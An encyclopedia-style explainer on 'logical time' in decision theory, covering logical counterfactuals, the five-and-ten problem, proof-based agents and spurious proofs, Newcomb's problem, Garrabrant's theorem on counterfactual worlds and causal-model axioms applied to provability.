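# Logical time: ordering logical facts by proof and computation to say which depends on which

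## Why logical facts seem to need an order

Logical time is an informal ordering of logical facts in which earlier facts can influence later ones but not the reverse. A logical fact is a statement that logic and mathematics alone can settle, such as that 91 is divisible by 7 or that a certain computer program returns 10. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of what makes a choice good, and comes mainly from researchers at and around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and from discussions on the online forum LessWrong. These researchers want an account of choice that still works when the agent making the choice is itself a program inside a larger program. What such an agent does is a logical fact, so asking what would happen if it did something else means supposing that a mathematical truth is false, and it is hard to say what follows from that. Physical events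 are easier to handle because causes come before effects and one can imagine changing an effect while leaving its causes alone. Logical time is an attempt to think about mathematics in the same way.

### A choice between five dollars and ten

An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about money. Let A() be the agent's program and U() the program for its environment. U() runs A() and returns the agent's payoff, which is 5 if A() returns 5 and 10 if A() returns 10. Both programs are deterministic, so the same code always gives the same result, and the agent has the source code of both. *Embedded Agency* (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of their own environment, uses this "five-and-ten problem" as its central example.

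Suppose that A() returns 10. This follows from its code, as the value of a sum follows from its terms. Yet a good reason for taking the $10 should involve comparing it with taking the $5, which means reasoning from the premise "A() returns 5". That premise is false in the same way as "2 + 2 = 5". A claim about what would hold if a false logical statement were true is called a logical counterfactual. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein (2015) call this a "counterpossible", a term from philosophy, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*.

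Some logical counterfactuals sound sensible. If P were equal to NP (roughly, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve), the cryptography that protects the internet would fail. Soares and Fallenstein observe that this would still seem right to someone who had a proof that P and NP differ. Similarly, mathematicians believed that the Taniyama conjecture implied Fermat's Last Theorem before anyone knew whether the conjecture was true, and they would not have considered "2 = 1 implies Fermat's Last Theorem" a comparable claim.

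In ordinary logic, "if φ then ψ" is false only when φ is true and ψ is false, so it is true whenever φ is false. If A() returns 10, then "if A() = 5 then U() = 5" is true, but so are "if A() = 5 then U() = 0" and "if A() = 5 then U() = 1,000,000". The corresponding fact about proofs is that one can derive any statement from a contradiction (the principle of explosion). Conditional probability doesn't help either. The probability of a payoff given an action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action, so an agent that is certain it will not take the $5 has to divide zero by zero.

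### Agents that act on proofs

One way around this is to let the agent use only what it can prove, in the hope that it will not prove which action it takes before it has compared the available actions. The usual theory for this is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. A statement is provable in PA when a finite chain of deductions leads from the axioms to it, and a computer can check such a chain. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, so PA can express statements about what programs return and about what is provable in PA itself.

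Two theorems limit what PA can prove about itself. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem says that if PA is consistent (its axioms don't lead to a contradiction), then PA does not prove that it is consistent. Löb's theorem is more general. It says that, for any statement P, if PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA proves P. So PA can prove that its proofs of P are reliable only when it proves P anyway. Gödel's theorem is the case where P is a contradiction. "If a contradiction is provable, then it is true" amounts to the claim that PA is consistent, and if PA proved that claim, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove the contradiction.

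In *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, Vladimir Slepnev (2010) described an agent of this sort, called a proof-based agent. It searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if the agent takes this action, the world program returns this payoff", and then takes the action with the highest proved payoff. Slepnev argued that false premises do no damage. If the agent ever derived a contradiction from the premise that it takes some action, it could also prove that the action brings an arbitrarily high payoff. It would then take that action, so the premise would be true and PA would be inconsistent. Therefore, if PA is consistent, the agent never finds such a derivation. A commenter on the post noticed that the agent cannot use this argument to rule out further proofs, because it would have to know that PA is consistent.

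The argument guarantees only that the statement about the action the agent takes is true. Another commenter on Slepnev's post imagined a search that finds "action 1 brings 5" and "action 2 brings 1,000". The agent takes action 2 and gets 1,000, but nothing shows that action 1 would have brought 5, except in the weak sense that the conditional can be proved.

In the five-and-ten problem, Demski and Garrabrant show how this can lead an agent to take $5 when it could take $10. The agent looks for a proof of some sentence of the form "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0", and suppose that P is provable. Then the agent, if it searches for long enough, finds a proof and returns 5. U() then returns 5, so the first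 half of P is true, and the second half is true because its premise is false. Hence if P is provable, P is true. This argument can be carried out in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves P, and the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking does not help the agent, because its own action makes the proved sentence true. They admit that the example slightly favors the $5, since the agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 only by default. An agent that tries short proofs first takes the $10 here, but spurious proofs can be short too, and they stay short when the environment becomes harder to predict.

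Even if real agents are never quite certain of their own behaviour, Demski and Garrabrant argue that a little doubt often leaves the problem in place, or makes the counterfactual well defined without making it reasonable. For instance, an agent might almost always turn left, and turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. When it considers turning right, it assumes that it is damaged and expects the other bad consequences of that, so it keeps turning left for a bad reason. Forcing the agent to try every action at random now and then gives it real data, but only about actions that nobody could predict. For example, a security guard might get away with a single random theft, but an employer who could foresee a policy of theft would never hire the guard.

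Proof search also goes wrong when an agent applies it to a program other than itself. Soares and Fallenstein take a program that always returns "Low", in a setting where High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1, and use a proof-based procedure to look for the program's best action. PA proves that the program never returns Med. By explosion, PA also proves that if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3, so if the procedure tries Med before High, it recommends Med. In a longer treatment, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask whether such a program counts as an agent at all, or whether a rock with "Low" on it would qualify too. Whether or not the program is an agent, the procedure has not found what would happen if it returned something else.

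### Intervention, and what time contributes

For physical systems there is a precise method of answering "what if" questions, which statisticians and philosophers call intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates it with a gas grill. Three equations describe the grill, with levels running from 0 (off or raw) to 3 (high or well done):

- gas level = gas connected × knob setting
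- flame = gas level × igniter
- how well the meat cooks = flame × meat on the grill

With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter on and the meat in place, the gas level is 3, the flame is 3 and the meat comes out well done. To see what would have happened with a low flame, we intervene on the flame by replacing its equation with "flame = 1", keeping the other equations and working out the results again. The meat now comes out rare. The knob and the gas level stay at 3, because the flame no longer depends on the gas level and changing the flame affects only what depends on it.

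Drawing these equations with an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it directly gives a directed acyclic graph, in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable. Because there are no loops, one can list the variables so that each comes after everything it depends on. For a grill, this order is the order in time, since gas flows before it burns and the flame burns before the meat is done. Garrabrant treats "causal" and "temporal" as synonyms in the slides of a talk on causal inference.

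Intervening on an agent's choice blocks a kind of inference that is valid but misleading. In an example from *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, an agent takes the option with the highest value, and the sixth option is worth 6. If the agent supposes that it takes the sixth option, it can infer that this option is worth at least 7, since otherwise it would have taken a better one. This inference runs backward from the choice to the reasons for it. If the agent intervenes on its choice instead, the values of the options do not change.

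Logic has no such direction. "If φ then ψ" is equivalent to "if not ψ then not φ", and both are equivalent to "not φ, or ψ". Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this point in an exchange with Gary Drescher that appears in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010). One can infer an earthquake from a burglar alarm or an alarm from an earthquake, but causation runs only from the earthquake to the alarm. Classical logic can express both inferences but not the direction of causation. Anyone who wants to intervene on a logical fact therefore has to get the direction of dependence from somewhere else.

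### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, is the standard case against using physical time to order logical facts. Physical time might seem suitable because programs run on machines, which exist in time. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents the problem as follows. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty.

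If the arrows follow physical time, the contents of the box come before the choice. Intervening on the choice does not change the contents, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever the box contains. Agents who reason this way usually get $1,000. If the predictor is 99% accurate, they average $11,000, while agents who take one box average $990,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the prediction depends on the choice, even though no signal travels back in time. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because both results depend on the same sum, and neither calculator influences the other. Similarly, the predictor has an accurate model of the agent's decision procedure, so her prediction and the agent's action are two results of one computation. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with a medical condition that makes people want to smoke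 and also gives them cancer. The condition is correlated with the choice to smoke, but it contains no model of the chooser, and refraining from smoking does not remove it.

Many philosophers still hold that the predictor rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she responds only to what the agent will do, not to how the agent decides, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. A person who finds the calculator comparison convincing, and still wants to reason by intervention, needs a graph in which the prediction is downstream of the choice. A graph ordered by physical time puts the prediction upstream, because it is made before the choice.

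### Logical time

The idea of logical time addresses this gap. Its main statement is Abram Demski's *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018). Demski traces the term to a conference call with a few friends and colleagues, and does not remember who used it first. A commenter on the post, who seems to have been present at the start, recalls the example that prompted it. A traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver who is expert at reading faces will give him a lift only if he expects payment in town. The driver has just caught the traveller lying, so repeating the promise to pay is useless. The traveller has to show that he has since thought through a sequence in which one version of him took the ride and did not pay, the driver learned from this, and a later version of him died in the desert. None of this has happened, but the traveller can still come after it in logical time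 if his present decision depends on having worked it out.

Demski's own, plainer example is a chess player who considers moving a bishop, plays out the game in her head, sees that she would lose in several moves and leaves the bishop where it is. The losing game is never played on the board, but it is a logical fact about chess. The game she does play depends on that fact, so the real game is later in logical time than the imaginary one. Similarly, to predict something is to try to get later in logical time than the thing predicted.

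Garrabrant had used the idea earlier in 2018, in a post that Demski credits. He described the world as a graph of nodes and arrows, with the agent as one of the nodes. A node is in the agent's past if arrows lead from it to the agent, and in the agent's future if arrows lead from the agent to it. All other nodes are "space-like separated" from the agent, a phrase from relativity for events too far apart for either to affect the other. The past, in this sense, is what the agent observes, and the future is what it controls. A coin that landed yesterday but has had no effect on the agent's program or observations is space-like separated from the agent, although it is physically in the past. Someone working out every fact in the network one by one could work out the space-like separated facts before or after the agent's output and get the same results.

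An agent may not want this kind of control. The sentence "You assign probability less than 1/2 to this sentence" is in the agent's future because the agent's own probability determines whether it is true. It is true if the agent assigns it a probability below 1/2 and false otherwise. Garrabrant wanted to argue that the usual justifications of Bayesian probability do not apply to such sentences, because they assume that believing something does not change it.

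The division into known past and unknown remainder is not clean, because an agent may only partly know a fact in its past. Suppose chance fixes a coin's bias, and the agent then watches some of the flips. The bias comes before the flips and the flips come before the agent, so the bias is in the agent's past, but the agent still does not know it exactly. Garrabrant suggested splitting each partly observed fact into an observed part and an unobserved part, but he left open whether this is always possible.

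Demski warns readers not to take the notion too seriously. He treats logical time as an aid to intuition that "adds nothing, formally", since a picture of logical time is just a picture of which logical facts depend on which. He also had no interest in attempts to define it, apart from formal work on logical causality itself. His warning seems right for the chess player and the traveller, since in both stories one has to know what depends on what before one can say which comes later. The order has to come from something more definite, and Demski offers a candidate in a reply to a comment, where he says that logical truth is timeless but any logical system has to prove its theorems in some order.

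### Where the order is plain, and where it is not

In a short program the order can be there to read off. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor takes three lines, where 1 stands for taking the opaque box alone and 2 for taking both:

```
choice = agent()
opaque = 1000000 if choice == 1 else 0
payoff = opaque if choice == 1 else opaque + 1000
```

The second line uses the result of the first, and the third uses the results of both. We can intervene as we did with the grill, by replacing the first line and running the rest. Setting "choice = 1" gives a payoff of 1,000,000, and setting "choice = 2" gives 1,000. The prediction depends on the choice because the program computes it from the choice, regardless of which comes first in time. Slepnev writes the problem in nearly this form. A later program, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, also calls the agent's code once for the prediction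 and once for the action.

The example is easy because of how it is written. Suppose the second line instead called agent2(), which always returns the same answer as agent() but computes it differently. The second line would no longer read the first, and replacing the first line would leave the opaque box unchanged. *Controlling Constant Programs* describes the general difficulty: a program without parameters has a fixed output and no marked place where a choice goes in. One has to discover the dependence on the agent, which the program's text may not show.

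According to *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, an agent using Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory adds nodes for the outputs of computations to its causal graph and chooses as though it controlled its own computation's output. The theory does not specify how to draw the arrows among these nodes. Soares and Fallenstein tried one formalisation with a graph and another with proof search. They reported that they had no method for constructing the graph and no rule for passing changes along it, and that the proof search, which used no graph, ran into the principle of explosion.

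Yudkowsky had suggested to Drescher that someone might construct a full directed acyclic graph of mathematical facts, showing which facts make others true. Drescher asked whether the links in such a graph would be logical inferences or something else, and what would keep it free of loops. Yudkowsky called this part of the theory unfinished. Thirteen years later, *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) still listed "something like a formal theory of logical causality" among the things that functional decision theory, the successor to Yudkowsky's proposal, would need.

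## How to tell whether an order can support interventions

One can test an ordering of logical facts before knowing how to construct it, because any order that supports interventions must produce a certain pattern of counterfactuals. In 2015, researchers at or connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked out two such tests. The first checks for loops, in which supposing one falsehood leads to a second and supposing the second leads to the first. The second test checks whether a proposed logical counterfactual satisfies three rules that hold for interventions in ordinary causal models, such as the model of the grill.

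### Worlds, rankings and graphs

Garrabrant set out the test for loops in *Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds* (2015). A world, in Garrabrant's sense, is any set of sentences in the language of Peano arithmetic. These are the sentences that hold in that world, and they may contradict one another. The actual world is the set of all true sentences of arithmetic. A function C takes each sentence φ to a world C(φ), the world one gets by correctly supposing φ. Garrabrant does not say what C is and assumes only two things about it:

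- φ holds in C(φ).
- If φ is true, C(φ) is the actual world, so supposing a truth changes nothing.

One way to describe such a function C is to rank worlds with another function f, which gives each world a number. C(φ) is the world with the highest number among those in which φ holds. Garrabrant then says C "optimizes" f.

Another way is to use a directed acyclic graph, in which each sentence sits at a node and several sentences may share one. To be consistent with the graph, C must map sentences at the same node to the same world. Also, if C(φ) differs from the actual world about a sentence ψ, there must be a chain of sentences whose nodes follow the arrows from φ's node to ψ's, and C(φ) must differ from the actual world about every sentence in the chain. A change can therefore reach ψ only through other changes.

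A reader of the post asked how arrows between pairs of sentences could represent a rule of inference that needs two premises. A sentence can have several incoming arrows, and the condition requires only that at least one of them come from a changed sentence. The graph limits where changes can spread but does not specify what the changes are.

A nontrivial cycle is a list of sentences in which each sentence holds in the world of the next, the last holds in the world of the first, and the worlds are not all the same. Garrabrant's theorem is that four conditions on C are equivalent:

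1. C optimizes some function f.
2. C is consistent with some directed acyclic graph.
3. C has no nontrivial cycles.
4. C optimizes some partial order, which is a ranking that may leave some pairs of worlds uncompared.

### Why the four conditions are equivalent

The proof goes round the list, deriving each condition from the one before it and condition 1 from condition 4.

A ranking of worlds gives a graph with one node for each world that C produces. Each sentence φ belongs to the node for C(φ). The actual world's node has an arrow coming in from every other node. Among those other nodes, an arrow runs from each lower-ranked world to each higher-ranked one. The graph has no loops, since the arrows among the other nodes always go up in rank and no arrow leaves the actual world's node.

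Now suppose that ψ has different truth values in C(φ) and the actual world. If ψ is true in the actual world, it is at the actual world's node, and an arrow leads there from φ's node. If ψ is false in the actual world, it is true in C(φ). C(ψ) is the highest-ranked world in which ψ is true, so either C(φ) and C(ψ) are the same world and the two sentences share a node, or C(ψ) ranks higher and an arrow leads from φ to ψ.

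**A graph rules out nontrivial cycles.** Suppose there is a nontrivial cycle, in which each sentence holds in the next one's world. If one of the sentences is true, its world is the actual world, so the sentence before it is also true, and so on around the cycle. All the worlds are then the actual world, so the cycle is trivial. If every sentence is false, each one holds in the next one's world but not in the actual world, so the graph has a path to it from the next one. Unless all the sentences share a node, these paths join into a loop, which the graph cannot contain. If they do share a node, their worlds are the same, so the cycle is again trivial.

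If C has no nontrivial cycles, we can construct a partial order on worlds. For each sentence φ, we rank C(φ) above every other world that C produces and in which φ holds, then add the rankings that follow from these. No world can end up above itself, because the sentences involved would then form a nontrivial cycle. We rank the worlds that C never produces below all the rest.

**From a partial order to a ranking by numbers.** There are only as many sentences as natural numbers, so one can list the worlds that C produces and assign them positive numbers one at a time. Each new number must be greater than those of the lower-ranked worlds already numbered and less than those of the higher-ranked ones. Such a number always exists because there is another number between any two. All other worlds get 0.

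One commenter tried to extend the theorem to reasoners who do not know every logical truth, using probabilities instead of sentences that either hold or don't. In that version, a graph still implies the other three conditions, but a ranking no longer guarantees a graph.

### A cycle of two sentences

Suppose agent() and agent2(), which always return the same answer, use different methods to compute a score for taking only the opaque box. Each returns 1 (one box) if its score is positive and 2 (both boxes) if it is not. Both scores are in fact positive, so both programs return 1.

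If we intervene to make agent() return 2, the score inside agent() stays positive, because it is upstream of the output. It also seems right that agent2() would return 2, since the programs always agree. But we haven't intervened on agent2(), so its score would have to change. If we intervene on agent2() instead, its score stays the same and the score inside agent() would have to change.

| Supposition | agent() | agent2() | Score in agent() | Score in agent2() |
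|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | positive | positive |
| agent() = 2 | 2 | 2 | positive | not positive |
| agent2() = 2 | 2 | 2 | not positive | positive |

Each supposition holds in the other's world, but the two worlds disagree about the scores, so this is a nontrivial cycle. No ranking can produce it, because "agent() = 2" and "agent2() = 2" both hold in both worlds, so each supposition's world would have to outrank the other's. An acyclic graph can't produce it either, because it would need a path from each sentence to the other.

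The obvious way to avoid the cycle is to put both outputs at one node, much as Yudkowsky and Soares trace the displays of two calculators to a single sum. Supposing either output then means supposing both, so there is only one counterfactual world. One could also deny that changing one program's output changes the other's. Because both replies are reasonable, the example doesn't show that correct counterfactuals contain a cycle.

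Garrabrant leaves open whether cycles of logical counterfactuals exist. The simplest would be a pair of sentences that are clearly consequences of each other but lead to different worlds. A single convincing cycle would show that no ranking or acyclic graph can give the correct logical counterfactuals, including the order by proof length that Garrabrant also proposed in 2015.

Passing the test, however, shows little. Let C take every false sentence to the world in which all sentences hold, as the principle of explosion suggests. All false suppositions then lead to the same world, so there is no nontrivial cycle, but this C is useless for comparing $5 with $10. The graph that Garrabrant's proof constructs for it has two nodes, one for all the false sentences and one for all the true ones. Every graph constructed this way puts all the truths at a single node, so the theorem can show that some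 acyclic graph exists without showing which truths come before which.

### Departing from the actual world as late as possible

A commenter on *Optimal and Causal Counterfactual Worlds* found the theorem more intuitive with f read as the "time of first divergence from the real world". C(φ) is then the world that contains φ and departs from the actual world as late as possible. Logical time seems to require this, since a supposition should leave earlier facts unchanged. In the grill example, a low flame could come from a low knob setting, but C picks the world where only the flame and the meat differ, because a world with a different knob setting departs earlier. A nontrivial cycle is impossible, because each world in it would have to depart later than the next.

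The reading goes a little beyond the theorem, which assigns numbers to worlds rather than dates to facts. The time of departure may also not identify a single world. If the flame is low, the meat might be rare or somehow still well done, and both worlds depart from the actual one at the flame. In the model of the grill, the equation for the meat determines which one follows.

The same commenter connected the theorem with an older dispute about counterfactuals. Condition 4 is essentially the philosopher David Lewis's account, in which "if A were true, B would be true" holds when B is true in the worlds closest to ours where A is true. Judea Pearl, who developed the theory of causal models, objected that this ordering of worlds is too arbitrary. In Garrabrant's terms, Pearl holds that the graph comes from the structure of the problem and the ranking follows from the graph.

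### Three rules for interventions

David Galles and Pearl proposed three axioms for counterfactuals in causal models in 1998. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2000), in *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, worked out which kinds of model they describe. In words, the axioms are:

- **Effectiveness:** if we set X to x, then X has the value x.
- **Composition:** if setting X to x gives W the value w, then setting W to w as well changes nothing else.
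- **Reversibility:** if setting X to x and W to w gives Y the value y, and setting X to x and Y to y gives W the value w, then setting X to x alone gives Y the value y.

For example, turning the knob down to 1 lowers the gas level to 1, so by composition, also setting the gas level to 1 by hand makes no difference to the flame.

Reversibility is less obvious, but it follows from having an order. If Y comes before W, setting W cannot affect Y, so setting X alone gives Y the value y. If W comes before Y, setting Y cannot affect W, so setting X alone gives W the value w. By composition, also setting W to w makes no difference to Y, so setting X alone gives Y the value y in this case too.

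The reversibility axiom rules out a kind of two-way dependence. Setting the flame to 1 makes the meat rare. If making the meat rare by hand also lowered the flame to 1, the axiom would imply that the flame was at 1 before any intervention. It was at 3, so the dependence can run in only one direction.

A ranking of worlds can violate reversibility. *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (Halpern, 2011) shows this with three variables that are all actually 0. After the actual world (0, 0, 0), the closest world is (1, 0, 0), the next is (1, 1, 1), and the others are further away. Supposing that the first two variables are 1 leads to (1, 1, 1), where the third is 1. Supposing that the first and third are 1 leads to the same world, where the second is 1. By reversibility, supposing only that the first is 1 should then make the second 1, but it leads to (1, 0, 0), where the second is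 0.

This example passes Garrabrant's test because it comes from a ranking. Garrabrant's graph can put "the first is 1" and "the first two are 1" at separate nodes, and the theorem requires little connection between their worlds. In a causal model, the results of both interventions have to follow from the same set of equations.

A model can also obey reversibility and fail Garrabrant's test. Another of Halpern's examples amounts to three lamps in a circle, each lit exactly when the lamp before it is lit and the lamp after it is dark. Left alone, they all stay dark. Switching on lamp 1 by hand lights lamp 2 and leaves lamp 3 dark. Likewise, switching on lamp 2 lights only lamp 3, and switching on lamp 3 lights only lamp 1. Whichever lamps we set by hand, the equations have exactly one solution, which guarantees reversibility. But the three suppositions form a nontrivial cycle, so the model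 fails Garrabrant's test.

No measure of closeness can reproduce how the lamps behave. If lamp 1 is lit in a closest world where at least one lamp is lit, then that world is also a closest world where lamp 1 is lit, so lamp 2 is lit in it too. By the same argument, lamp 3 is lit in it, but switching on lamp 1 should leave lamp 3 dark. The same contradiction follows if we start with lamp 2 or lamp 3.

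Reversibility blocks loops between two variables but not longer ones. To rule out all loops, Halpern adds an axiom that if each variable in a chain of any length affects the next, the last does not affect the first.

### Testing provability

At a May 2015 workshop on decision theory held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a participant proposed using the Galles–Pearl axioms to check logical counterfactuals. The participant then applied them to a simple candidate, on which y is a counterfactual consequence of x if PA proves "if x then y". Proof-based agents search for conditionals of this kind. In provability logic, which studies what a theory can prove about provability, "PA proves φ" is written □φ, so the candidate is □(x → y). Here x and y stand for sentences, and the translation loses the link between a variable and its alternative values.

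This candidate has no nontrivial cycles. If PA proves that each sentence in a loop implies the next, it proves that they are all equivalent, so they have the same provable consequences.

Effectiveness becomes □(x → x), which holds because "if x then x" is a tautology. Composition becomes:

□(x → w) → (□((x ∧ w) → y) ↔ □(x → y))

This also holds, because if PA proves that x implies w, the same conclusions follow from x alone as from x and w together. More formally, the formula without its boxes is a tautology, so PA proves it. Whenever PA proves both "if A then B" and A, it also proves B, and applying this rule repeatedly gives the version with boxes.

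Reversibility becomes:

(□((x ∧ w) → y) ∧ □((x ∧ y) → w)) → □(x → y)

The axiom can fail. Let x be "0 = 0", let y be "PA is consistent" and let w be "PA does not prove 2 + 2 = 5". PA proves that y and w are equivalent, because a proof of 2 + 2 = 5 would make PA inconsistent, and an inconsistent PA would prove every statement, including 2 + 2 = 5. Both premises of the axiom are therefore true. The conclusion is false, because PA already proves "0 = 0", so proving y from it would prove y outright, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

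Reversibility fails in a more revealing way in the five-and-ten problem. Suppose that the agent takes the $10, and let x be "0 = 0", w be "A() = 5" and y be "U() = 5". PA proves that if the agent takes the $5, the payoff is 5, and that if the payoff is 5, the agent took the $5. Reversibility would then require PA to prove that the payoff is 5, but PA does not prove this, and it is false. The second implication goes from the payoff to the choice, although intervening on the payoff would not change the choice. The failure of reversibility therefore shows the lack of direction in logic that Yudkowsky had pointed out to Drescher.

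The workshop participant also derived a condition under which reversibility was supposed to hold. Without boxes, the formula is false only when x is true and y and w are both false, so it is equivalent to "x implies y, or x implies w". The participant concluded that reversibility holds for three given sentences if and only if PA proves this:

□((x → y) ∨ (x → w))

The "if" direction is correct. Suppose PA proves that x implies at least one of y and w. By the first premise of reversibility, x and w together imply y, so PA proves that x implies y in either case.

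The "only if" does not follow, because reversibility also holds whenever one of its premises is false. For example, if x is still "0 = 0" and y is still "PA is consistent", but w is "0 = 1", then the second premise becomes "PA proves its own inconsistency". This premise is false because everything PA proves is true, so the axiom holds. But PA does not prove "y or w", since that would again amount to proving its own consistency. The derivation fails where it moves the boxes inward on one side of an equivalence, because □(A → B) implies □A → □B but the converse can be false. For sentences that satisfy both premises, the condition is necessary and sufficient.

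One reader suggested that a failure of reversibility might be acceptable where there are loops, since a loop can have several stable states. Halpern gives a simple example with two variables that can each be 0 or 1 and must equal each other. Setting either to 1 makes the other 1, but without an intervention both can be 0. The participant agreed that losing reversibility seemed less serious than losing effectiveness or composition, and that logic might need such loops. This defence does not help with the five-and-ten problem, because U() runs A() but A() does not run U().

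The participant also suspected that causal loops are often a loose way to describe feedback over time, in which x affects y a moment later and y then affects x. The loop disappears once the times are written in. Halpern describes the same method for systems such as supply and demand, replacing each variable with a series of variables, one for each moment. Two programs that predict each other may also form a loop, but logical facts don't occur at moments in time, so unrolling this loop requires some other sequence, such as the steps of a proof or a computation.

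## Ordering facts by what is derived or computed from what

Each line of a proof comes after the lines that justify it. The most direct way to order logical facts is to do the same, placing each fact after the facts it follows from. In this derivation order, supposing a fact false would change only the facts that depend on it, just as lowering the flame on the grill changed only the meat.

### Seventeen and thirty

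A proposal on LessWrong considers the statements "2 divides 17", "17 is prime" and "2 + 2 = 4". In ordinary logic, the first implies the second because the first is false, and the second implies the third because the third is true. Neither implication works as a counterfactual. If 2 divided 17, 17 would not be prime, and if 17 were not prime, nothing would follow about 2 + 2. According to the proposal, the two cases differ in that 17 is prime because only 1 and 17 divide it, but 2 + 2 = 4 for reasons that don't involve 17 being prime.

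One statement "derives" another, in this sense, when the truth of the first is the reason for the truth of the second. The proposal requires the relation to have three properties:

- **Irreflexive:** no statement derives itself.
- **Asymmetric:** if A derives B, then B does not derive A.
- **Transitive:** if A derives B and B derives C, then A derives C.

The second property follows from the other two, since if two statements derived each other, each would derive itself. If we draw an arrow from each statement to the statements it derives, the graph has no loops. To suppose that a statement has the opposite truth value, we flip it and all its descendants and leave everything else unchanged.

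The proposal also answers a worry about contradictions. "If 2 divides 17, then 2 + 2 = 5" is true in ordinary logic because its premise is false. Supposing that 2 divides 17 makes the premise true, but 2 + 2 is still 4, so the conditional seems to fail. This is harmless if the conditional derives from its two parts, because it is then downstream of the supposition and can become false. But "if 2 divides 17, then 2 + 2 = 4" is downstream for the same reason, so the rule makes it false when it should stay true.

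The number 30 is a simpler example of the same fault. Both 2 and 3 divide it, and either is enough to make it composite. If we suppose that 2 does not divide 30, the rule flips "30 is composite" to "30 is prime", although 3 still divides it. The rule works for 17 because one extra divisor is enough to make a prime number composite, but a composite number may still have other divisors after one is removed. The proposal mentions that a statement can depend on several others through "or" as well as "and", but leaves the matter for later.

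Equations like those for the grill would solve this problem. The equation for "30 is composite" would make that fact true whenever at least one number from 2 to 29 divides 30. But an equation contains more information than an arrow, because it fixes a fact's value for every combination of values of the facts before it. The derivability relation doesn't supply these equations.

The proposal also leaves derivability undefined. Some readers suggested that A derives B when B can be proved from A, but this relation has neither of the first two properties. Every statement can be proved from itself, and equivalent statements can be proved from each other. "2 + 2 = 4" can also be proved from "17 is prime", or from any other premise.

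### How much arithmetic to keep

In *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference*, Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2017) divide counterfactual reasoning into three steps: hold some facts fixed, change the fact in question, and see how the change affects the rest. They warn against holding too much fixed. If we suppose that 5 + 7 = 13 but keep the fact that 5 + 7 = 12, then 12 = 13, and subtracting 12 from both sides gives 0 = 1. Multiplying by any number n then gives 0 = n, so all numbers are equal. They compare this to supposing that John wore his blue jacket instead of his green one, keeping the fact that his jacket was green, and concluding that blue is green.

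Their remedy is to relax what they hold fixed, a little at a time, until no contradiction results. For example, to suppose that 13 has the factors 2 and 6, they replace multiplication with a function that gives 2 × 6 = 13 and otherwise agrees with multiplication. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, objects that there is no clear way to escape contradiction when supposing a mathematical impossibility, and sometimes no reliable way to trace what follows from it. The altered multiplication illustrates the first objection. With 2 × 6 = 13 and 6 + 6 = 12, multiplying by 2 is no longer the same as doubling. One can accept this or change addition as well, and the instruction to keep as much as possible doesn't determine which to do.

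In later work on explanations within mathematics, Baron, Colyvan and Ripley suggest holding "upstream mathematics" fixed. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with the fact that 6 divides the product of any three consecutive positive whole numbers. At least one of the three is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3, so the product is a multiple of 2 × 3. Supposing that the first premise is false is meant to change the conclusion but nothing upstream of the premise. This is the right form for an intervention, but one must already know which mathematics is upstream to carry it out.

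### The first proof that a theorem prover finds

A commenter on Garrabrant's 2015 post about counterfactual worlds suggested drawing the arrows using a reference theorem prover, a program that lists theorems one by one by applying fixed rules to the axioms and to earlier theorems. Each theorem gets an arrow from every statement that its first proof uses directly. The arrows cannot form loops, because the program reaches a theorem only after reaching its premises. Supposing a theorem false can then change only that theorem and its descendants.

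Ordering facts by what is derived from what turns "the reason why" into something a computer could work out. Modus ponens, for example, derives ψ from φ and "if φ then ψ", so ψ has an incoming arrow from each. But if φ is false, ψ may still be true even though this proof of it fails, because a proof shows only that its premises are enough for the conclusion.

This problem is worse when ψ has a second proof. A prover that tries small divisors first will prove that 30 is composite from the fact that 2 divides it. The graph then has an arrow to "30 is composite" from "2 divides 30" but not from "3 divides 30". If we suppose that 2 does not divide 30, we may therefore conclude that 30 is prime, even though 3 still divides it.

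Drawing arrows for every proof would record both grounds, but the arrows wouldn't show which premises are needed together in one proof and which belong to separate proofs that are each sufficient alone. Giving each inference its own node, between its premises and its conclusion, makes this clear. Loops are harder to avoid. One can prove a = b from b = a and vice versa, so a graph of all proofs has arrows in both directions between them. Using only the first proof of each fact prevented such loops.

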